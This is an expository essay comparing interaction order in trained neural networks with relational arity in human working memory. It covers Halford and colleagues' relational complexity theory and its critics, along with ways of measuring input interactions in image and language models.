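# Whether interaction order in neural networks corresponds to relational arity in human cognition

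## Two ways of counting variables that act together

Interaction order and relational arity both count how many variables act together. Interaction order, a term from statistics and machine learning, is the number of inputs in a joint effect that cannot be split into the effects of smaller groups of those inputs. Researchers use it to describe what trained neural networks compute. Relational arity, a term from logic and cognitive psychology, is the number of things that a relation links. Some psychologists use it to measure how much a person can think about at once, and they put the limit at about four for adults. A network with thousands of inputs can have interactions among far more than four of them. That difference could be a sign that networks work with concepts no person could grasp, but only if the two counts measure the same thing.

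### Relations and functions

In mathematics a relation is a set of ordered lists, or tuples. Among a whale, a dolphin and a mouse, the relation "larger than" is the set of three pairs (whale, dolphin), (whale, mouse) and (dolphin, mouse). The order inside a pair matters, so (mouse, whale) is not in the set. The arity of a relation is the number of places in each tuple, and the items that fill those places are its arguments. "Larger than" has arity two, which makes it a binary relation. An attribute such as "ripe" has arity one. A love triangle, in which two people love a third, has arity three. Proportion has arity four, and the tuple (1, 2, 3, 6) belongs to it because 1/2 equals 3/6. In general, a relation of arity n is a subset of the n-tuples that one could form by taking the first item from one set, the second from another, and so on.

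A function gives exactly one output for each combination of inputs, and a list of every combination with its output is a relation. Changing the sign of a number takes one input, so its relation is a set of pairs (x, −x). Addition takes two inputs, so its relation is a set of triples that includes (3, 2, 5) and (5, 4, 9). A function f of n inputs becomes a relation of arity n + 1, the set of all tuples (x₁, …, xₙ, y) in which y = f(x₁, …, xₙ). The extra place holds the output and is easy to forget when comparing counts from different fields.

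Not every relation can be translated back into a function. "Larger than" is not a function from larger animals to smaller ones, because it pairs the whale with both the dolphin and the mouse. A relation also has no fixed inputs and output. The addition function only takes two numbers to their sum, but someone who knows the addition triples can also subtract, by finding the missing 2 in (3, ?, 5).

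Halford, Wilson and Phillips start from this translation in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, the 1998 paper behind much of the psychological side of the subject. They reason that any cognitive process is a function, because it takes inputs to outputs. A function is a kind of relation, so the relation's number of arguments might measure how demanding the process is. Their example is choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money a person has, the relation is binary, between money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion matters as well, and matters more to someone with plenty of money, the relation is ternary. Hunger could be a third factor, one that makes people spend freely unless they are really poor. The relation then has four arguments, the three factors and the restaurant.

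### Interactions

The word "interaction" has a stricter meaning in statistics than in ordinary talk, and the restaurant example is enough to show it. Let the outcome be what a person spends on dinner, in dollars, and let each factor have only two levels. The figures here are invented. In the simplest case they might look like this:

| | Ordinary evening | Important occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Little money | 10 | 20 |
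| Plenty of money | 30 | 40 |

An important occasion adds 10 dollars in both rows, and having plenty of money adds 20 dollars in both columns. The last cell is therefore predictable from the starting figure of 10 and these two effects: 10 + 10 + 20 = 40. Such an outcome is additive, meaning that both factors matter but neither changes the effect of the other.

Now suppose that importance counts for little when money is short:

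| | Ordinary evening | Important occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Little money | 10 | 12 |
| Plenty of money | 30 | 60 |

An important occasion now adds 2 dollars to the bill for one person and 30 for the other. If the separate effects, measured from the starting figure, simply added up, the well-off person's bill on an important occasion would be 10 + 2 + 20 = 32 dollars, but it is actually 60. The missing 28 dollars is the interaction, which equals 60 − 30 − 12 + 10 when calculated directly from the four cells. It involves two inputs, so it is a two-way interaction, or an interaction of order two.

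A three-way interaction appears when the two-way interaction itself depends on a third factor. Suppose the table above describes people who are not hungry, and a second table describes people who are. If hunger simply adds 5 dollars to every cell, the second table has 15 and 17 in its top row and 35 and 65 in its bottom row. Its interaction is 65 − 35 − 17 + 15 = 28, the same as in the first table, so there is no three-way interaction. But suppose hunger leaves the poor diner's spending at 10 and 12 and raises the well-off diner's to 40 and 90. The interaction among hungry people is then 90 − 40 − 12 + 10 = 48, and the three-way interaction is 48 − 28 = 20 dollars. Someone who knew all the separate effects and all the two-way interactions would predict that a hungry, well-off person spends 70 dollars on an important occasion, which is 20 dollars less than the actual 90.

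Higher orders follow the same pattern, so a four-way interaction is a three-way interaction that changes with a fourth factor. Any group of two or more inputs might interact, so the number of possible interactions grows quickly as inputs are added. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, 120 triples and, in total, 1,013 groups of two or more.

The two counts come closest in Halford and colleagues' comparison of relational complexity to the number of factors in an experiment. They treat an interaction among N factors as a relation among N + 1 variables because they count the outcome as a variable too. A person who can handle relations with at most four arguments should therefore be able to understand a three-way interaction but not a four-way one. Equating order four in a network with arity four in a person is then off by one, even if the two measures are otherwise comparable.

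### Networks and people

A trained neural network is a fixed function. An image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel and returns a score for each possible label. A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. In a simple network, the input passes through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, such as replacing negative values with zero. Without the nonlinear functions, the network would be an additive function of its inputs and would have no interactions. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data, and nobody decides which inputs should interact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers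 know every weight and can compute the output for any input, but still do not know how the network performs its task. They can, however, treat it like the dinner tables, with "this part of the image is visible" and "this part is masked" in place of rich and poor.

Working memory is the small amount of information that a person keeps available while thinking. It involves both processing and storage, which Halford and colleagues distinguish with the example of adding 79 and 86 in one's head. Adding 9 and 6 is processing, because the person uses both numbers at once to get an answer. The person then has to remember the partial result while adding the tens, which is storage. The limit on arity applies to processing.

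Researchers first estimated how many items people can hold in memory. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller proposed about seven, and later research has lowered the figure to four or five, according to Quanta Magazine's *Overtaxed Working Memory Knocks the Brain Out of Sync* (2018). Nine unrelated letters are hard to remember, but CIAFBINSA is easy for anyone who notices three American agencies in it, an example from *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). Psychologists call each such group a chunk, and the limit applies to chunks rather than letters. They disagree about why the limit exists. In *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, Sathe, Pavlick and Frank list as an open question whether computation imposes limits beyond those of anatomy.

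### Four meanings of "order"

Much of the confusion between the two fields comes from the word "order". In statistics and much of machine learning, the order of an interaction is the number of inputs in it, so the 20 dollars above are an interaction of order three.

Psychologists who study relational complexity sometimes use "order" to mean the number of arguments a relation takes. Halford and colleagues, for example, ask whether a ternary relation can be reduced to "lower order relations", meaning binary ones. "Arity" is the safer word because it has no second meaning in statistics.

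In the psychology of analogy, a "higher-order relation" is a relation that takes other relations as its arguments. "John shouts at Tom" links two people, so it is first-order. "John's shouting at Tom caused Tom to hit John" links two such facts, and can be written as cause(shout-at(John, Tom), hit(Tom, John)). Researchers on analogy care about this structure because it can carry over to other situations. If a dog barks at a cat and this causes the cat to scratch the dog, the individuals and actions are different but the pattern of causes is the same. Order in this sense measures how deeply relations are nested, not how many arguments each one takes. "Cause" still takes only two arguments, like "larger than". One could nest causes ten deep without using any relation of arity above two, while "John played cricket at the Oval on Sunday" links four things with no nesting. Nesting and arity do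 affect each other in practice, since Halford and colleagues hold that steps embedded in a hierarchy raise the processing load.

Some machine-learning papers use "order" in yet another sense. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) and *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) study the interaction of one pair of inputs at a time, and use "order" for the number of other inputs present during the measurement. "Context size" is a clearer name for that number, because the interaction is still between two inputs even when fifty others are present. A reader who took "high-order" in these papers to mean "among many inputs" would mistake their results for evidence of a large gap between networks and people, which the measurements don't test for.

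### The inference that joins the two counts

One argument is that neural networks must contain concepts people cannot understand, because networks have interactions among many inputs while people can process relations among only about four variables at once. The parts of this argument come from different sources. On the human side, the forum post *Draft/WIP*, on working memory as a bottleneck in research, claims that nobody can invent an idea that requires keeping thirty parts in mind at once, though it adds that people get around this by learning to treat a cluster of ideas as one. On the machine side, Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, suggests that extra parallel hardware could give a digital mind "something like a greater working memory equivalent", allowing it to consider more things in a decision.

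Some evidence suggests that interactions make models harder for people to use. *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (2022) reports a user study in which adding higher-order interactions to a model improved its performance but made it less interpretable, with pairwise interactions as the best compromise. This finding is about convenience, though, since a model can be harder to read and still be possible to understand.

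Some researchers defend the conclusion without using the argument. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose that language models may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. Their formal case compares the number of possible properties of a model's internal states with the number of finite descriptions, and does not depend on how many variables interact. They leave it to experiments to determine whether trained models use such distinctions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the opposite conjecture, that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise to data they did not see in training. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

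So the argument from counting has to stand on its own, which requires the two counts to be comparable. There are decent reasons to think they might be. Every function is a relation, and psychologists have used statistical interactions to measure the human limit. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) takes the order of an interaction as a direct measure of how complex a problem is for the person interpreting it. But the variables in a network are usually pixels or tokens, while the variables in a person's working memory are chunks, which can be of any size. For example, fifty pixels that interact in a classifier may form a single chunk, such as an eye, for the person looking at the picture.

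## Relational arity and the limit of about four

The figure of four depends on how Halford and colleagues define a task's processing complexity. They count the interacting variables that a person must represent in parallel, meaning all at once in a single decision, to perform the task's hardest step using the least demanding strategy people have for the task. A task with many steps can therefore have low complexity if none of them is hard, as with counting the peas in a box.

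*Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, a published reply to critics, explains that a person can put eight items in order step by step. Two of the critics had wrongly supposed that this would need a relation with eight arguments. Given "A is bigger than C" and "A is bigger than B", the order could be ABC or ACB, and "B is bigger than C" settles it. That decision involves three items and no later one needs more, so the complexity of the whole task is three.

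Other tasks are short but hard to split. "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" has nine words, and most people can't make sense of it at first. It means that the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept. The reader has to find the subjects of three verbs and the objects of two of them, and can't be sure of any of these until the whole sentence is clear. English speakers have no routine for working through such a sentence piece by piece, so they must make several decisions together.

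"Fido is a dog" is unary, "the mare is the mother of the foal" is binary, the relation between velocity, distance and time is ternary, and proportion, a/b = c/d, is quaternary. Someone who understands proportion can find any one of the four numbers from the other three, so 3/4 = 9/? gives 12 and 3/? = 9/12 gives 4. Halford and colleagues call this omnidirectional access and treat it as a mark of knowing a relation rather than having learned a response.

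Halford and colleagues describe an experiment by Andrews and Halford that shows why they count within a single decision. Young children learned that a red block goes above a green one and that the green one goes above a blue one. Some children built the tower, which they could do one pair at a time. Others had to say in advance whether red or blue would be higher, which required combining both facts in their heads. Building was easier. The experimenters then varied the number of relations in a single decision while keeping the format the same. This number accounted for most of the variation in performance, and once it was taken into account, building and predicting did not differ significantly.

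### The reduction test

Some relations have more arguments than necessary. Halford and colleagues therefore look for a relation's effective arity, the smallest arity it can be reduced to without losing information. To test whether a relation can be reduced, they split it into relations of lower arity, rejoin these, and compare the result with the original.

Their example begins with three facts:

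- John played tennis at the school.
- John played soccer at the park.
- Mark played soccer at the park.

This looks like a ternary relation between a person, a game and a place, but it can be split into two tables that both contain the game. One table records who played what: (John, tennis), (John, soccer) and (Mark, soccer). The other records where each game is played: (tennis, school) and (soccer, park). Rejoining them means matching each pair in the first table with every place listed for that game in the second. John's tennis goes with the school, and John's soccer and Mark's soccer both go with the park. This recovers exactly the original three facts because the game determines the place, whoever is playing, so the effective arity is two.

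Adding a fourth fact, that Mark played soccer at the school, leaves the table of persons and games unchanged but puts the pair (soccer, school) in the table of games and places. Rejoining the two tables then matches John's soccer with the school as well as the park, which produces the false triple (John, soccer, school).

Splitting the relation along a different column doesn't help, because joining on the person or the place also produces false facts. Another option is to join all three pairwise tables, so that a fact must agree with every table to be kept. The third table records who was where: (John, school), (John, park), (Mark, park) and (Mark, school). The false facts from each method are listed below.

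| False fact | Joined on game | Joined on person | Joined on place | All three tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John, soccer, school | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| John, tennis, park | no | yes | no | no |
| Mark, tennis, school | no | no | yes | no |

Using all three tables removes two of the false facts but leaves the one that John played soccer at the school. Every pair in it is true, since John played soccer at the park, Mark played soccer at the school, and John played tennis at the school. Only the combination is false, and no table of pairs can record that, so the relation is irreducibly ternary.

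One could object that any relation becomes binary if each event gets its own name. If John playing tennis at the school is called "event 1", the relation breaks up into the pairs (event 1, John), (event 1, tennis) and (event 1, school). Halford and colleagues reply that creating the name requires considering the person, the game and the place together, so the pairs are useful only afterwards. They also think it implausible that people already have such names for a task they have never seen.

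Splitting the soccer relation into pairwise tables loses only a little information, since it adds one false fact to four true ones. Splitting other relations loses all of it. Halford and colleagues give the example x > yz, where x, y and z are positive rational numbers. For any y and z there is a large enough x, and for any x and z there is a small enough y. Every possible pair therefore appears in every pairwise table, so the tables don't rule out any combination of x, y and z.

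The choice between two tables and three matters for their most important ternary example, transitive inference. If Ann is taller than Bea, and Bea is taller than Cat, then Ann is taller than Cat. Halford and colleagues treat this as a relation with three arguments, the two premises and the conclusion. If Dee is shorter than all three, splitting the relation at the second premise and rejoining it produces invalid inferences, such as "Bea is taller than Cat, and Cat is taller than Dee, so Ann is taller than Dee". They conclude that no collection of binary relations can reproduce transitive inference. But a third table, pairing first premises with conclusions, removes every invalid inference in this example, because it never pairs "Bea is taller than Cat" with "Ann is taller than Dee". Transitive inference is therefore reducible by the standard that the soccer relation passes.

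This does not make transitive inference a binary task for a person, who would have to check three tables against one another and so may well have to think about three things at once. Halford and colleagues allow for this with a psychological definition of effective arity, which counts only the ways of splitting and rejoining a relation that people can carry out. A relation's effective arity for a person may therefore differ from its mathematical effective arity, and has to be determined empirically.

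### Where the number four comes from

The 1998 article bases its limit on research on chunks. Broadbent found in 1975 that people tend to recall items from memory in groups of about three, and suggested that Miller's seven might be the combined output of two systems that hold three or four items each. In 1984 Fisher found that people scanning a visual display most often processed four items in parallel, with a range of three to five. Halford and two colleagues put the capacity of currently active memory at four or five items in 1988. A review by Schneider and Detweiler also arrived at about four. In *How working memory capacity constrains the learning of relational concepts*, Chuderski and Chuderska (2013) cite Nelson Cowan's 2001 work for an average capacity of three or four chunks, with individuals ranging from about one to six.

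All of these are counts of chunks. Halford and colleagues turn them into a limit on arity by equating chunks with dimensions, their word for the variables that a relation links. They argue that both are independent units of information that can be of any size. For example, each of the four details in "John played cricket at the Oval on Sunday" could equally be a chunk or a value on a dimension. If people can process about four chunks in parallel, they should be able to process about four dimensions, or one quaternary relation. Because the estimates vary, Halford and colleagues call this a soft limit. They also draw some support from a survey of researchers who interpret statistical interactions.

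The identification is the weakest step in the argument, and the authors' own replies to critics show why. One critic, Navon, asked what the relational complexity of remembering a string of digits is, and how it grows as the string goes from three digits to seven. The authors replied that it doesn't grow, because an ordered list is a set of pairs, (first place, 8), (second place, 3) and so on, which makes it a binary relation however long it gets. But then a person who can recall only four digits has shown a limit on the number of items, not on arity. The cricket sentence has a similar problem. When another critic took it as an example of effective arity four, the authors answered that it is just a list and that its effective arity is indeterminate, because the reduction test needs a whole set of facts.

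Two sets of exercises in the reply show how a dimension, which has to vary, differs from an item or chunk in memory, which need not. The first set is x + 4 = 7, x + 3 = 7, x + 4 = 8 and x + 3 = 8. The second is x + 1 = 7, x + 1 = 8, x + 1 = 5 and x + 1 = 6. Each equation has five symbols. In the first set the number added, the total and the answer all vary, so the authors count three dimensions. In the second the number added is always 1, which leaves two dimensions.

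Four may still be the right number. Citing later work by Halford and colleagues, Chuderski and Chuderska report that accuracy falls sharply as the arity of a relation rises, and that few people can handle relations with more than four arguments. This is better evidence than memory for lists because it comes from tasks that require people to use relations.

### Arity or the number of bindings

Some psychologists describe the limit in terms of bindings instead. A binding links an item to a role. To understand that John loves Mary, a person has to bind John to the role of lover and Mary to the role of loved; swapping them would mean that Mary loves John. Kroger (2004) reads Halford's 1993 definition of complexity as the number of bindings a person must maintain at once.

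For a single fact, the number of dimensions equals the number of role bindings, since a relation with three arguments has three roles to fill. The two counts differ when there are several facts. Suppose a mare is the mother of a foal, loves it and feeds it. There are three relations and six bindings, but Halford and colleagues count only two dimensions, the mare and the foal, and hold that a person can superimpose the three relations with little extra effort. Two separate binary relations also have as many bindings as one quaternary relation but are much less complex. With ten possible items for each role, there are 200 possible pairs across the two binary relations and 10,000 possible combinations in the quaternary one. The quaternary relation also links six pairs of variables, compared with two for the binary relations.

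The difference also matters for learning. Chuderski and Chuderska compare the 1998 theory with a computer model by Doumas and colleagues. In that model, someone learning a relation needs one chunk of working memory for each role and another for the item that fills it, so a binary relation takes up four chunks, a ternary one six and a quaternary one eight. After learning, each role and its item fit into one chunk. On this model, working memory should matter most for learning binary relations, because hardly anybody could learn the larger ones by working memory alone. Chuderski and Chuderska derive the opposite prediction from the 1998 theory, that differences in memory should matter most at four dimensions, because nearly everyone has room for two or three.

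Chuderski and Chuderska gave 243 people a test in which each problem shows six strings of four letters that follow a hidden rule and three strings that break it. For example, OEEO, LSSL and BVVB follow the rule that the outer letters match each other and so do the inner ones. Participants had to write down the rule. A second version used odd and even digits instead of letters. Memory tasks predicted success on the test, and Chuderski and Chuderska report that the link weakened as the rules became more complex, which favours the model by Doumas and colleagues. But the drop was uneven. On the letter problems, the correlation with memory for digits fell from 0.42 for binary rules to 0.30 for quaternary ones, while the correlation with memory for letters was 0.36, 0.39 and 0.34 across the three levels of complexity.

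The arity labels on the rules are also questionable. In Chuderski and Chuderska's example of a ternary rule, one letter differs from the other three and is always in one of the two middle places, as in ZEZZ and LLUL. Each string contains exactly two different letters, so the rule can be simplified to say that the outer letters match and the inner letters don't. That takes two pairwise comparisons, the same as the binary example. Their quaternary example requires that the first letter differs from the second or the third or both, and that the third differs from the fourth. This rule can also be simplified, because the first half involves only three letters and the second half only two, so no part needs all four. Participants may not have noticed these shortcuts, but the definition of complexity refers to the least demanding strategy available. At least for these examples, the experiment doesn't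 compare the arities it was meant to.

Later work hasn't settled whether load depends on arity or on the number of bindings. In *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations*, Chuderski (2022) suggests as a working hypothesis that the brain keeps each item and its role active in step with each other and out of step with other pairs. This pattern may become unstable with three or more bindings, so the instability would begin slightly below four. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* combines the two accounts, using relational complexity to define how demanding a task is and treating binding as the way a person fills the roles. *Relational Integration Demands Are Tracked by Temporally Delayed Neural Representations in Alpha and Beta Rhythms*, a study of brain activity, warns that researchers often confuse relational complexity with general working memory load, which takes no account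 of how the items are related.

### Objections to the metric

In a commentary published alongside the 1998 article, John Sweller, who had used a similar measure in his research on teaching, thought the new one promising. But he worried that nobody can count the dimensions of a task without knowing what a particular person has already chunked. The relation between distance, speed and time nominally has three dimensions, but a novice who still has to work out what each term means faces more, and an expert who recognises the type of problem faces fewer. Sweller also pointed to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Some versions of it are sixteen times as hard as others, even though they have identical logic and differ only in their cover stories.

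Another of Sweller's examples was a puzzle: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Most people find this surprisingly hard, though the same problem is easy with numbers. If Sunday is 1, Friday is 6 and tomorrow is x, then x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, so x is 4 and tomorrow is Wednesday. Sweller took the two versions to have the same relational complexity, in which case complexity could not explain why one is harder.

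The reply to this is that problems with the same logic can differ in complexity because people solve them by different processes. Someone who has learned algebra can do the number version in small steps, each at most ternary, such as 5 − 2 = 3. The days version has no familiar steps, so the solver has to plan some, which requires first representing the structure of the whole problem. The reply attributes the load to this requirement. It accepts Sweller's main point and says that any analysis needs a process model, an account of how people perform the task, which researchers have to check independently. It also acknowledges that this can be a lot of work.

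The answer is reasonable, but it changes what the metric measures. The effective arity of the soccer relation follows from four facts, and anyone can work it out on paper. The limit of four applies only to processing complexity, which, as in the days puzzle, depends on who is solving the problem and how.

Juan Pascual-Leone, who had measured children's mental capacity since the 1960s, made a harsher criticism. If people solve a problem that seems to have too many dimensions, Halford and colleagues can always say that they chunked it, recoding several items as one, or segmented it, splitting it into steps. For example, Halford and colleagues count about eight dimensions in one move of the four-disc Tower of Hanoi. Pascual-Leone argued that without rules for when chunking and segmentation occur, they are "theoretical loopholes for explaining away empirical anomalies".

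In response, the authors point to the reduction test and to the constraints they had set on chunking. People can't use the relations between items while those items are chunked, and chunks take experience to form, so experimenters can prevent chunking by using unfamiliar material. The authors rely most on the constraint that interacting variables can't be dealt with one after another, because each one changes what the others mean. They also say they had predicted effects of complexity before anyone observed them, in tasks about balancing a beam, testing hypotheses and understanding other people's minds. These predictions are the best part of the answer, because a loophole can only help to explain results that are already known.

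Pascual-Leone also disputed the count for proportion. He argued that a person who sees that 4/12 = 32/96 has to handle the ratios and the idea of proportion as well as the four numbers, and after removing overlaps he counted six units. The authors say that the count depends on what the person does. Someone who calculates 4/8 = 0.5 and 12/24 = 0.5 and then compares the results splits the problem into ternary steps. But understanding why this method works requires grasping how all four numbers are related, and they maintain that this involves four dimensions, not six.

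Pascual-Leone also had data on age. If the capacity for quaternary relations arrives at about eleven, and four is the adult limit, then performance on a suitable series of tasks should stop improving at that age. He reported that it kept improving in his experiments. The authors questioned his alternative, which by their reckoning would have people processing seven dimensions in parallel from the age of fifteen, and said that he had no evidence for this. The improvement may also come from teenagers getting better at chunking, but without a separate test of what they had chunked, that explanation is open to the same objection Pascual-Leone raised.

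Phillips, who helped develop the theory, has found arity difficult to count. *Measuring relational complexity in oddity discrimination tasks* gives the example of picking out a circle shown with two triangles. The odd shape is different from a second shape, and the second is the same as a third. "Different", "same" and "and" each take two arguments, so the task might be binary. But "and" joins two relations with two arguments each, which makes four, or three if the shape that appears twice is counted once. Phillips proposes settling such cases with a method from database design that breaks a task into its simplest relevant facts. By this method, the task is binary. He admits that deciding which things and relations are relevant is potentially the weakest step, because it relies on common sense.

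### An ordinal scale

Halford and colleagues propose their metric as an ordinal scale, which ranks tasks and people without measuring how far apart they are. A quaternary relation should be harder than a ternary one, but the step from three to four need not be the same size as the step from two to three. Birney, in *The Measurement of Task Complexity and Cognitive Ability*, notes that the quantitative structure underneath the ranking is largely unknown. A relation with forty arguments would therefore rank above the human limit, but an ordinal scale can't show that it is ten times too complex.

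Birney tested the ranking in adults with three kinds of problem. He took two from earlier research, puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie, and sentences of varying complexity. He designed the third, a puzzle based on Latin squares (grids in which each symbol appears once in every row and column), to be new to the participants, to need only a few rules and to put little strain on memory. As expected, accuracy and response times changed reliably with relational complexity. The correlations between performance and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, were generally inconsistent across the three tasks. They also differed in important ways from the pattern expected from other kinds of complexity in intelligence testing, in which performance correlates more strongly with fluid intelligence as problems become more complex.

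Birney also argues that the usual evidence can be circular. Researchers may use people's scores to show that a task is complex, then use the same scores to show how much complexity those people can handle. He says that to avoid this, researchers need to study how individuals differ, not just compare average scores across tasks.

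## How interaction order is measured in a trained network

Networks are much easier to experiment on than people. Researchers can run a network on the same input thousands of times, hiding (or "masking") a different part each time, without fatigue or learning affecting the results. They might paint over patches of an image with an average colour, or replace words in a sentence with a special mask token. The value that replaces a hidden input is called the baseline.

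Each run has to produce a single number, written v(T) when the network sees only the inputs in the set T. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Huiqi Deng and colleagues) uses the log-odds of the correct label for an image classifier. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses a score for how much probability a text-writing model still gives to its original answer when part of the prompt is missing. An input with n parts has 2ⁿ possible maskings, so ten words have 1,024 and twenty words have over a million.

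### Interactions from masked inputs

Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show why scoring words separately isn't enough. Such a method gives "never" and "fails" positive scores, although neither word is positive by itself. Masking "never" leaves "Her acting fails to impress" and turns the review negative.

Suppose a researcher masks only "never", "fails" and "impress", and the network gives higher scores to more favourable reviews. The scores here are invented:

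| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| never | −1 |
| fails | −2 |
| impress | 2 |
| never, fails | 1 |
| never, impress | −2 |
| fails, impress | −2 |
| never, fails, impress | 4 |

The interaction of a set S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. A subset gets a plus sign if it lacks an even number of the members of S, and a minus sign if it lacks an odd number. For "never" and "fails", the interaction is 1 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = 4. For all three words, it is

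4 − 1 − (−2) − (−2) + (−1) + (−2) + 2 − 0 = 6.

This is the calculation from the dinner tables, with "masked" as each factor's starting level. Game theorists call the result the Harsanyi dividend, and mathematicians call the procedure the Möbius transform.

The interactions add up to the output. For example, when only "fails" and "impress" are visible, the score is −2 for "fails", plus 2 for "impress", minus 2 for their interaction, which gives −2 as in the table. Some researchers call these AND-type interactions because, like a logical AND, each one contributes only if all its inputs are visible. The order of the whole function is the size of the largest set whose interaction isn't zero, which is three in this example. In a real network hardly any interaction is exactly zero, so the order would nearly always equal the number of inputs. Researchers therefore measure how strong the interactions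 of each order are.

### Averages as the baseline

The formula above measures every effect relative to the output for the fully masked input. Analysis of variance (ANOVA), the usual method in statistics, instead uses the mean output over some distribution of inputs, such as the data. The effect of one input is how much the mean shifts when that input is fixed at a particular value. An interaction among several inputs is the shift from fixing them all, minus the effects of every smaller group of those inputs. If the inputs vary independently, each effect accounts for a separate share of the variance in the output.

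The Fourier decomposition that Kang and colleagues use is a special case of this, in which each input has an even chance of being visible or masked. Its baseline is the mean output over all 2ⁿ maskings. The coefficient for a set T is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) v(S),

where the sum runs over every possible set S of visible inputs and |S ∩ T| is the number of inputs that S and T have in common. The square of the coefficient is the variance that T accounts for. For the three words, the two methods give these results:

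| Words | AND-type interaction | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| never | −1 | 6% |
| fails | −2 | 1% |
| impress | 2 | 6% |
| never, fails | 4 | 72% |
| never, impress | −3 | 0% |
| fails, impress | −2 | 1% |
| all three | 6 | 13% |

Both methods find that the function has order three, but their results differ on how much the third order matters. The largest AND-type interaction is among all three words, whereas pairs account for nearly three-quarters of the variance in the Fourier decomposition. This is because the Fourier coefficient for "never" and "fails" averages over the maskings with and without "impress". The joint effect of "never" and "fails" is 4 when "impress" is masked and 10 when it is visible, so the average includes part of the three-way interaction. A paper that claims a network's interactions are mostly low-order therefore has to specify which decomposition it used.

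### Context size

Deng and colleagues measure something else. They take two inputs, i and j, and a context S, which is a set of other inputs that stay visible. They then calculate

v(S + i + j) − v(S + i) − v(S + j) + v(S),

which is the amount by which the presence of j changes the effect of i. Finally, they average this over all contexts of size m. This m is the context size, which they call the order.

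For "never" and "fails", the measure is 4 at m = 0 and 10 at m = 1. The increase of 6 is the three-way interaction, which appears once "impress" is in the context. In general, the measure at context size m mixes AND-type interactions of every order from 2 to m + 2.

An example with ten inputs shows how this affects the results. Suppose the output is 1 when inputs 1 and 2 are both visible and 0 otherwise. The measure for inputs 1 and 2 is then 1 at every context size m from 0 to 8. Now suppose the output is 1 only when inputs 1 to 5 are all visible. The measure for inputs 1 and 2 is then the fraction of contexts that contain inputs 3, 4 and 5. At m = 3, only one of the 56 contexts contains all three, so the measure is 1/56. At m = 6, 10 of the 28 contexts do, so the measure is 10/28, which is 20 times as large. At m = 8, the only context contains all eight other inputs, so the measure is 1.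 If the output is 1 only when all ten inputs are visible, the measure is 0 at every m below 8 and 1 at m = 8.

| Inputs the output needs | m = 0 | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 | m = 6 | m = 7 | m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five | 0 | 1/56 | 4/56 | 10/56 | 20/56 | 35/56 | 1 |
| Ten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the same for all three functions. A ten-way interaction would be expected to produce a large value at a large context size, but an ordinary pairwise interaction produces one too. The conference slides for *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* nevertheless describe these results in terms of "complex concepts" composed of a very large number of patches. The measure is easier to interpret at m = 0, where it is exactly the AND-type interaction between the two inputs alone.

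### Strong at both ends and weak in the middle

Deng and colleagues measured the average strength of these interactions in several image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG-16 and four versions of ResNet) trained on the standard photo collections CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. They used square patches as the inputs because computing interactions between individual pixels would have taken too long. For each network, they used 50 images that it had classified correctly, 200 pairs of nearby patches in each image, 13 context sizes and 100 random contexts of each size. They also tested small networks on two data tables, one with 12 facts about each person in a census and the other with 10 measurements of television broadcasts.

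In all of these networks, interaction strength followed a U-shape. It was usually high when the context contained less than 10% or more than 90% of the inputs, and low when it contained about half. Deng and colleagues call this a representation bottleneck, meaning that networks have trouble learning interactions in medium-sized contexts. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* extends the finding to five vision transformers, five networks that classify three-dimensional shapes, and four BERT-type language models, which classified film reviews and news stories and judged whether sentences were grammatical. The U-shape appeared by the tenth pass through the training data and remained until the end of training.

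These strengths are relative, because the researchers divide each one by the average across context sizes. The strengths also leave out each interaction's weight in the output. Deng and colleagues prove that the output is a weighted sum of these pairwise terms plus the separate effects of each input, and the weights shrink as the context grows. With ten inputs, a term at m = 8 counts for only a ninth as much as an equally strong term at m = 0. With hundreds of patches, the terms at the far right of the U each count for very little.

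Their explanation for the U-shape is about training. A network learns an interaction by adjusting its weights in the direction that each context calls for. If different contexts call for unrelated directions, the adjustments tend to cancel. Two inputs out of ten have only one possible context of size 0 and one of size 8, but 70 of size 4, so the cancellation is worst in the middle. Deng and colleagues derive that the strength of learning at context size m is proportional to

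(n − m − 1) / (n(n − 1)√C(n − 2, m)),

where C(n − 2, m) is the number of contexts of that size. For ten inputs, this gives a strength at m = 4 of about 7% of the strength at m = 0, and at m = 8 of about 11%.

The predicted curve matches the measured ones on ImageNet only after Deng and colleagues replace the number of inputs with a smaller number. They justify this by saying that networks represent their inputs redundantly. The proof also assumes that the adjustments average out to zero and that those from different contexts are independent. They found that the average was close to zero in a ResNet. Independence is harder to believe, since two contexts of the same size often share many patches.

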